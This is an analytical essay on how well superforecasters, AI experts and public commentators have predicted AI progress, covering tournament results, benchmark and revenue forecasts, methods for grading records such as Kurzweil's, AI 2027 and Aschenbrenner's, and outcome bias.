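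Karvetski reports that Satopää and colleagues found in the tournament data that superforecasters were better than their peers at limiting noise. Karvetski's own data fit this. When several people forecast the same question on the same day, the typical spread was 4.6 percentage points among superforecasters and 10.2 among members of the public. Part of the difference may come from superforecasters reading one another's arguments, which would make them agree more even when they were wrong.

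An employer can test a candidate for noise before any outcomes are known by asking the same question twice, a few weeks apart, if nothing relevant has happened in between. If the candidate has forgotten the first answer and gives a very different one, at least one of the two was badly off. Consistent answers are only weak evidence of skill, since a person who always says 50% is also consistent. To find out whether the candidate is biased or uninformed, the employer would still need to see how a fair number of forecasts turned out.

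## Whether forecasting skill carries over to AI

The Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly about world politics, and its forecasters usually learned within months whether they had been right. A government that asks a superforecaster what AI will be like in 2035 needs the same skill to work on a different subject and over a much longer period.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. From June to October they made forecasts on 172 questions, debated their differences and revised their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' accuracy.

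Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the superforecasters' skill carried over to subjects in which they had no special training.

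Two simple methods, always predicting no change and extending the recent trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. They had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

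### Four questions about AI

The two groups were much further apart on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
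| Score on MMLU (school and university exams) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

For the benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. Such figures favour optimists, because someone who in 2022 expected perfect scores within a year would have given all three results nearly 100%, despite being badly wrong about the pace. The table is good evidence that both groups expected too little progress, but it could not have shown that a group expected too much.

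### How strongly the results favour the experts

Each ratio in the table is a likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Multiplying the probabilities for the four outcomes implies that the superforecasters gave all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts 1 in 500, so the results favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But multiplying assumes that learning one result would not have changed anyone's forecast of the next. A superforecaster who heard in advance that AI would do far better than expected on MATH would surely have raised the probabilities for MMLU and the Olympiad too.

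Suppose instead that the groups agreed about what fast AI progress would bring and disagreed only about how likely it was. Say superforecasters gave it a 12% chance and experts 30%, and both groups gave each of the four outcomes an 80% chance if progress was fast and no chance otherwise. Superforecasters would then have given each outcome 9.6% and experts 24%, very close to the real averages. The chance of all four would be 12% × 0.8⁴ = 4.9% for superforecasters and 12.3% for experts, a ratio of 2.5, the same as for a single question. The real ratios vary, with a typical value of 2.8, so if the four forecasts reflect one shared misjudgement, the evidence is worth about 3 to 1.

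The true figure is much nearer to 3 than to 65. Three of the four outcomes are test scores of language models, and the same improvements raised all three. The tournament's forecasts of spending also suggest a common cause. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that spending on the largest training runs was growing by between 34% and 91% a year. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* puts the superforecasters' forecasts of that growth at 6% to 11% and the experts' at 6% to 20%. More training improves a model at many tasks at once, so anyone who underestimated spending would probably have been too pessimistic about every benchmark.

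The Olympiad result is somewhat separate because it required long proofs, not just short answers. If the four questions had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio would be roughly 2.8 to the power of 1.6, or about 5.

For some decisions, the choice of ratio barely matters. One question that resolves in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Someone who trusted both groups equally before seeing the results would have said 5%. Weighting the experts 3 to 1 raises that to 7%, and weighting them 65 to 1 raises it to 8.9%. A yes would favour the experts by another 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

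### Better informed or just more optimistic

The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more, or because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field. The tournament's climate questions suggest that optimism played a part. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The specialists predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI, where progress was fast.

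Knowledge of recent AI results also mattered, at least early in the tournament. Forecasters commissioned in 2021 by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, expected AI to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. Most of the jump came from Minerva, a model announced that summer. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that superforecasters had not taken Minerva into account in the first stage of the tournament. They gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would be above 55%, although the score had already reached 50%. AI experts did not make this mistake, perhaps only because they had heard the news. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament but still expected less progress than the experts.

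Steinhardt ranked the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, about level with himself and ahead of the tournament's AI experts. The superforecasters came next, followed by the forecasters he had paid on another platform, Hypermind. Anyone can join Metaculus, so its crowd's success suggests that people who follow AI closely can forecast it well without being AI researchers. The evidence is limited because the ranking covers two benchmarks. The tournament had also asked about 2024, which had not yet arrived when he made the ranking, so he judged its participants partly against newer Metaculus forecasts.

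A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did. He attributes the change partly to effort, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were written probabilities with a small reward for accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as an improvement in researchers' calibration by the second year. The two years are not really comparable, though, because nobody scored the hallway remarks. But an expert's casual opinion about AI may be much worse than the forecast the same expert would write down.

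### What the missing correlation can exclude

The institute also checked whether the most accurate short-range forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, hoping to learn whose views on long-range dangers deserve more weight. All the correlations between accuracy and these estimates were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so a result near zero rules out correlations beyond about 0.15 in either direction. That limit applies to measured accuracy, which measures skill imprecisely. If one question has a reliability of 0.03, as in the Good Judgment Project, 38 independent questions together have a reliability of 0.54. This noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, here 0.73, so the limit for true skill is about 0.2. If the 38 questions were so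 closely related that they counted as ten, the limit for true skill would be about 0.3.

The tournament therefore rules out a strong tendency for skilled forecasters to be more or less worried than others, but it could easily have missed a modest one. If the true correlation between measured accuracy and risk estimates were 0.1, a sample of this size would have only about a 25% chance of producing a significant result.

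Even a strong correlation would have shown only that people who forecast accurately three years ahead tend to share a view of the next 75 years. That would have been a reason to take the view more seriously, but not a test of whether it is right about 2100.

### How people who follow AI forecast 2025

The tournament's participants mostly did not work on AI, whereas 73% of the 421 forecasters in AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025 reported some professional or academic experience in AI. AI Digest is a website about AI progress, and the forecasters came mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI analysed the results.

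| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
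| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for most of the benchmarks were good, though the near-perfect one for FrontierMath involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors largely cancelled out.

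The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure explains roughly two fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had extended a trend of two- to threefold growth.

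Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

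The forecasters were reasonably good at judging their own uncertainty. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the seven questions in the table, 77% of these ranges contained the answer, but only 58% did for the revenue question.

People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no better at forecasting 2025 than people who expected it later. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), and it is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. This is partly because people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about what they mean. One person may think that an AI that scores 80% on software problems will soon replace programmers, while another thinks the tests leave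 out most of a programmer's job.

The survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks whether they expected human-level intelligence sooner or later, so the results support 2040 about as much as 2030. This is a problem for an inference in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next round of the survey. It suggests that, given this accuracy, AI would "naively" seem to be on course for human-level intelligence in 2030, the forecasters' median date.

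### Forecasts for 2026

The questions in the new AI Digest survey run to the end of 2026, but a separate monthly panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public offers earlier evidence. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The forecast was still clearly too low, but the small number of problems partly explains why progress appeared to be five years ahead of it.

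In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the figure for Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

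The superforecasters have revised their views of AI faster than the experts have. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both groups rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, is now 2047, three years before the experts'. The superforecasters' gap with the experts in 2022 therefore seems to have come more from a poor starting point, which they corrected as evidence arrived, than from a fixed limit on their ability. It is not yet known whether their new forecasts are more accurate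 than the experts'.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with AI progress over the past 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Company leaders see unreleased models, which should help them forecast. They also profit when others expect rapid progress, so they would probably have made bold predictions even without special knowledge. Because progress was fast in this period, their results don't show whether they forecast well because of what they knew or because their incentives favored bold predictions.

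### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-range forecasts from the past are a poor source of evidence. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that many were too vague to judge or too hard to check, and few came with probabilities. One exception is a set of forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, all of which could be checked by 2022. He asked which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

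In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists beat generalists in forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage. This suggests that if experts can't beat well-informed outsiders over five years, there is little reason to expect them to do so over 25.

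The specialists' advantage depended partly on how history turned out. Their lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war instead. They also list serious weaknesses in the study, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and little time for forecasters to think. The study is fair evidence that expertise can help over 25 years on some subjects, but it can't establish how often.

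A client can check one aspect of a long-range forecast immediately. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A constant 1% yearly risk gives a 63% chance of the event happening at least once in a century. People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Someone who puts the risk of an AI disaster at 3% a year and at 10% over 25 years is consistent only if they expect the yearly risk to fall sharply, because a constant 3% would give 53%. A consistent forecast can still be wrong, and someone who starts with too high a yearly risk and then adds too little for later years can end up with a good 25-year forecast by accident.

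### When to ask a specialist

General forecasting skill should carry over best to questions where the important facts are public and similar cases provide a base rate or a trend. One example is whether a company will release a model by June. A superforecaster can learn the company's past release dates in a few hours, and a specialist who ignores those dates will probably do worse.

Specialists have more to add when a recent or obscure result changes the outlook, as Minerva did, or when they understand causes that will still matter in twenty years. For example, an engineer may know that a proposed chip can't be made in quantity before 2029, even if chip performance has been rising steeply. One specialist could have quickly corrected the superforecasters' early mistake over Minerva by telling them about the result. Asking both groups to forecast after they have exchanged information is usually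 better than choosing between them. But it doesn't protect against errors they share, and in 2022 both groups underestimated AI progress.

Generalist forecasts have also become much cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that nobody yet knows how far this extends to other kinds. In the latest Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin indistinguishable from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). An organisation planning its AI strategy could get its routine forecasts from software and pay specialists to look for important facts the software has missed.

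## Scoring individual records of AI predictions

The surveys in the last section used the same questions for everyone and scoring rules set in advance. But most people with influence over AI strategy made their predictions in books, essays and interviews, on subjects they chose and usually without probabilities. Graders have to interpret and score these predictions afterwards, and two honest graders can reach very different results.

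### Two scores for Ray Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true, and journalists often repeat the figure. According to an article quoted in Luu's *Futurist predictions*, the figure comes from 147 predictions, of which 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

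Outside graders were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reported that volunteers had graded about half of the predictions for 2009 as right. Armstrong thought this was pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead, though he considered Kurzweil a very poor judge of his own record. In the follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions and rated more than half of them strongly wrong.

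Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains little of the gap, because counting the 12 late predictions as misses only lowers his score from 86% to 78%. The two sides did not grade identical lists, which may explain some of the rest. Kurzweil and Armstrong also interpreted the text differently and, as a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out, split the same passages into predictions at different points. If a paragraph makes five claims and four come true, a grader who treats it as one prediction records a miss, while one who splits it records four hits and a miss. If each claim has an independent 80% chance of being right, the first grader will mark only 33% of five-claim paragraphs correct.

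Vague wording leaves even more room for disagreement. "In 2019, cars drive themselves" could mean that all cars do, most do, or at least one does. Graders tend to choose readings that favor forecasters they like and count against those they dislike. Honest misunderstandings usually hurt the forecaster, because most claims a grader might mistakenly read into a sentence are false.

A comment on *Kurzweil's predictions* proposes a way to measure how generous graders are. Some graders, who don't know who made the predictions, would see the original statements. Others would see the opposite statements, such as "Cars do not drive themselves". If 60% of the first group accept a statement and 55% of the second group accept its opposite, the total is 115%, so at least some graders are too generous.

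A hit rate also gives every prediction the same weight. Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that AI will reach human level by 2029, is still unresolved, and it matters more than dozens of correct predictions about portable computers. For the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky reviewed old predictions by science fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov. He found no clear numerical standard for good or bad accuracy, and he judged informally how hard each prediction had been.

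### Why 33 hits out of 69 says little

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, avoids several of these problems. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them and gives reasons. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partly right predictions get half credit and 67% if they get full credit.

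We can judge the forecasters' skill from these percentages only if we know how likely the events were. The table shows how many hits someone could expect from picking events of the same kind at random.

| Average chance of such an event | Hits expected from 69 random picks | What 33 hits would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Far better than luck |
| 35% | 24 | Better than luck, which would do as well about 2% of the time |
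| 50% | 35 | No better than luck |
| 65% | 45 | Much worse than luck |

The State of AI Report's website also says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. That is plausible, and would put the record near the top of the table, but nobody wrote down beforehand how likely each event was.

The missing probabilities matter just as much, because the same record is consistent with very different Brier scores. If partial hits count as misses, a forecaster who gave every prediction a 50% chance would score 0.25. One who gave every prediction 90% would score a very poor 0.43, and one who gave 80% to the 33 that came true and 20% to the rest would score an excellent 0.04.

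The report's predictions about companies and products scored 75% with half credit, compared with 38% each for those about investment and geopolitics. The difference could be real, but it is based on ten predictions in the first category and four in each of the others.

Many of the misses were wrong only about timing. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It did not, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the conflict. Scoring still needs a strict deadline, because without one almost any prediction could eventually be counted as correct.

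Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, publishes predictions that are easier to score. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones at about 20%, so readers can check her calibration. She also gave a median of $110 billion for the combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, with a range from $60 billion to $300 billion, so readers can tell how much a given result would surprise her.

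Some scorecards have the opposite weakness to a self-written ledger. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of its 12 forecasts had settled, and only the one about a gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Someone who said "no" to every prediction would have been right on four of those five without knowing anything about AI.

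### One rule for several records

It is fairer to grade different people by the same rule, even an imperfect one. The rule used here has four parts.

1. A statement counts if an outsider can check it and it has a date, or the context makes the date clear.
2. Words have the meaning an ordinary reader would have given them at the time. If two readings lead to different verdicts, the grader reports both.
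3. A forecast is a hit if it comes true by its date, and late if it needs up to half as much time again. A forecast made ten months ahead therefore gets five months of grace, after which it is a miss.
4. A hit earns more credit the less informed people expected it at the time.

Six records are worth comparing. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021. He reviewed it with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might become superhuman within about three years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay dates from June 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months.

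The sceptics are the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the technology writer Ed Zitron. Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) describes some of his challenges to AI optimists, and Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks Zitron's claims. The table applies the first three parts of the rule to some of the best-known predictions. Because these predictions are well known, they can't be used to calculate anyone's hit rate.

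| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 | Late 2022 | Hit |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly in 2026 | More than a billion | Hit |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Political camps use separate technology by 2026 | Did not happen | Miss |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5%, and 81% by the end of the year | Miss |
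| *AI 2027* | Leading AI company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Hit |
| Aschenbrenner | $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 | On course for $650–700 billion | Hit |
| Aschenbrenner | $100 billion yearly AI revenue rate by mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together by July, neither alone | Hit or miss |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Not in the world as a whole | Miss |
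| Marcus | AI will not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It was not | Hit |
| Marcus | A 2025 forecast of great progress in AI mathematics is "pure fantasy" | AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026 | Miss |
| Zitron | Meta is dying (November 2024) | Revenue rose 22% in 2025 | Miss |

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 story deserves a lot of credit for difficulty because he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and finds 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. If partly right predictions get half credit, the score falls from 83% for 2022 to 70% for 2023 and 56% for 2024. The grader spent only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after consulting Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

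Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and that developers would then combine them into agents. He told Collier that he had reasoned from what existing technology could obviously do next, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, AI propaganda to transform politics, and agents to emerge from training on games such as Diplomacy. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

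*AI 2027* can be scored differently, and its authors do so by estimating how fast reality is moving compared with the story. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, something expected in 12 months takes 18.5, just beyond the grace period in the rule above. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and the median is 84%, partly because seven of them concern computing power, which grew nearly as fast as expected. The authors preferred the lower figure because they did not want computing power to dominate.

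*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress took six, which is 83% of the predicted pace. This is a more favorable result than the forecasters gave themselves, so people evidently don't always grade their own predictions as generously as Kurzweil did.

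By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimated pace to 70–90%, which makes a typical prediction late but not a miss. The new estimate is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because AI Futures Project had dropped older predictions, including the slow mid-2025 benchmarks. Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the public ranked AI much lower among national problems than predicted.

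The verdict on one measure changed again in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, their own model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. That was a forecasting error, even though the result was in the direction of their general view.

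The speed-up is in dispute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks extra computing power for experiments explains much of it. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. But when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best AI models, their answers implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast.

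The main event in the *AI 2027* scenario is not due until 2027, and if it doesn't happen then, the forecast was not necessarily bad. The forecasters called 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Those medians also change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A grader can score each version of a forecast for as long as it stood, as the Good Judgment Project did, so that nobody can pick the best one afterwards.

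### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the sceptics

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion in revenue shows why graders should wait. In *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026), Jamie Harris called it Aschenbrenner's clearest miss because the highest count at the time was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, though the forecast still failed if it was for a single company.

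Aschenbrenner's forecast of infrastructure spending was too low but much closer than most, according to a summary of *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* (Matthews, 2026). A scorecard that shares the title of his essay, *Situational Awareness* (2026), marks three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leaders in 2026, which weakens the essay's argument about American dominance. The predictions on track concern AI capabilities, the pace of scaling and investment. The returns of Aschenbrenner's fund depended on much the same things, so they add little evidence beyond the predictions themselves.

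The score for Amodei's forecast also depends on how the forecast is read. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but an ordinary listener in 2025 would have taken "code" to mean code in general. Todd suggests that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it took between six and 18 months. Under the rule, a six-month forecast is late after six months and a miss after nine, so the leaders' forecasts range from hits to clear misses. They were still more accurate than the forecasts of people who assumed slow progress.

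Marcus was right that Elon Musk's AI deadlines would slip, and unlike most critics, he offered to bet a million dollars on it. In April 2024, Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. He now expects AI to be superhuman at all digital work by the end of 2027. But few experts believed the 2025 deadline, so Marcus earns little credit for difficulty.

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, made the mathematics forecast that Marcus dismissed, and it was much harder to make. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, and Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Most people therefore shared Marcus's doubts, but by calling the forecast "pure fantasy" he expressed near certainty, which a proper scoring rule would penalize heavily.

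Marcus's largest open test is a set of ten challenges that he put to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, with a deadline at the end of 2027. In September 2026 Marcus judged that AI had met approximately none of them. He is grading his own bet, so an independent verdict would be stronger evidence.

Zitron's forecast was a clear miss. Luu also examined the argument behind it and found that Zitron had used unreliable estimates of Facebook's traffic and ignored Meta's profits, which rose 48% in 2024. A forecaster with sound reasons can miss just as often, so a grader who has time should record the reasoning as well as the outcome.

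### How many insights are in a record

If the results of Kokotajlo's 35 graded predictions had a correlation of 0.3, they would count as about three independent predictions. The 69 predictions in the State of AI Report span eight years and topics from medicine to company mergers, so their results may be less correlated. With a correlation of 0.05, they would count as about 16. Both correlations are guesses, but a varied list of predictions with an ordinary hit rate may well contain more information about skill than a single scenario that proved highly accurate.

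Many of the correct predictions in these records follow from one belief, that more computation and better algorithms would keep making AI more capable. Anyone who held it could expect bigger training runs, higher benchmark scores, useful agents, rising revenue and a shortage of chips. The belief is much less useful for predicting politics, public opinion or whether competitors can catch up, and many of the wrong predictions concern those subjects, such as AI propaganda in Kokotajlo's first scenario, China and public concern in *AI 2027*, and open models in Aschenbrenner's essay.

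Kokotajlo made some correct predictions that scaling does not explain. He foresaw the fight over chip exports, and he predicted that companies would move beyond chatbots that simply deny having feelings. His record may contain three or four separate insights, compared with one or two in Aschenbrenner's.

A single insight can still be valuable. Matthews, a journalist, warned in 2015 that speculative worries about AI were distracting charitable donors, and now says he was plainly wrong. At that time, taking powerful AI seriously could make a person look foolish, yet some people built careers on it. According to Kokotajlo, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was predicting in the 2000s that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. New evidence also supported their belief after 2020, when AI repeatedly progressed faster than many forecasters expected. People who held this belief early, gave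 reasons and kept acting on it seem to have understood something that most experts missed.

However, many people have believed that computers would soon transform the world, and the public mainly remembers those whose timing was good. Suppose that in 2015, 50 people believed in scaling because they had studied the evidence, and another 150 believed in it because they expected every new technology to succeed. Progress since then has proved all 200 right. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a believer picked at random still has only a 25% chance of being one of those who studied the evidence.

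Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing quickly, but most of his predictions for 2019 were still wrong. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* reports that futurists who applied a few big ideas to every subject generally did badly, "whether or not their favored big ideas were correct". Being right about scaling is therefore weak evidence that someone will be right about chip factories or elections.

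These people's predictions about other technologies would help separate the two groups. Suppose that 80% of the general enthusiasts also predicted another revolution that didn't happen, such as driverless cars everywhere by 2020, but only 20% of the careful believers did. A believer with no such failed prediction would then have a 57% chance of being careful, up from 25%.

A grader can also check parts of the belief separately. According to a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, Bio Anchors, was about right on spending and chip prices but far off on progress in algorithms. Someone who got all three right, and for the reasons they gave, would deserve more credit than someone who only expected AI to improve.

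The best evidence would be a complete list of early predictions about AI, which nobody has compiled yet. Grading thousands of old statements used to be impractical, but AI models can now do much of the grading. Cotra used them to help score her own forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Future disagreements among people who all believe in scaling will also be informative, because the results will test something other than that shared belief. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that it will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Tadepalli agrees that AI is speeding up AI research but thinks that outperforming experts at virtually everything may have to wait for data from other fields.

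## Judging the decision as well as the result

A score shows whether a prediction came true, but not whether the person had good reasons for making it. People who know how a decision turned out also find it hard to judge the reasons for it fairly. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the result reveals nothing new about the decision.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which people judged the same decision more favorably when it turned out well. In the first, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and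 −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. The researchers asked eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

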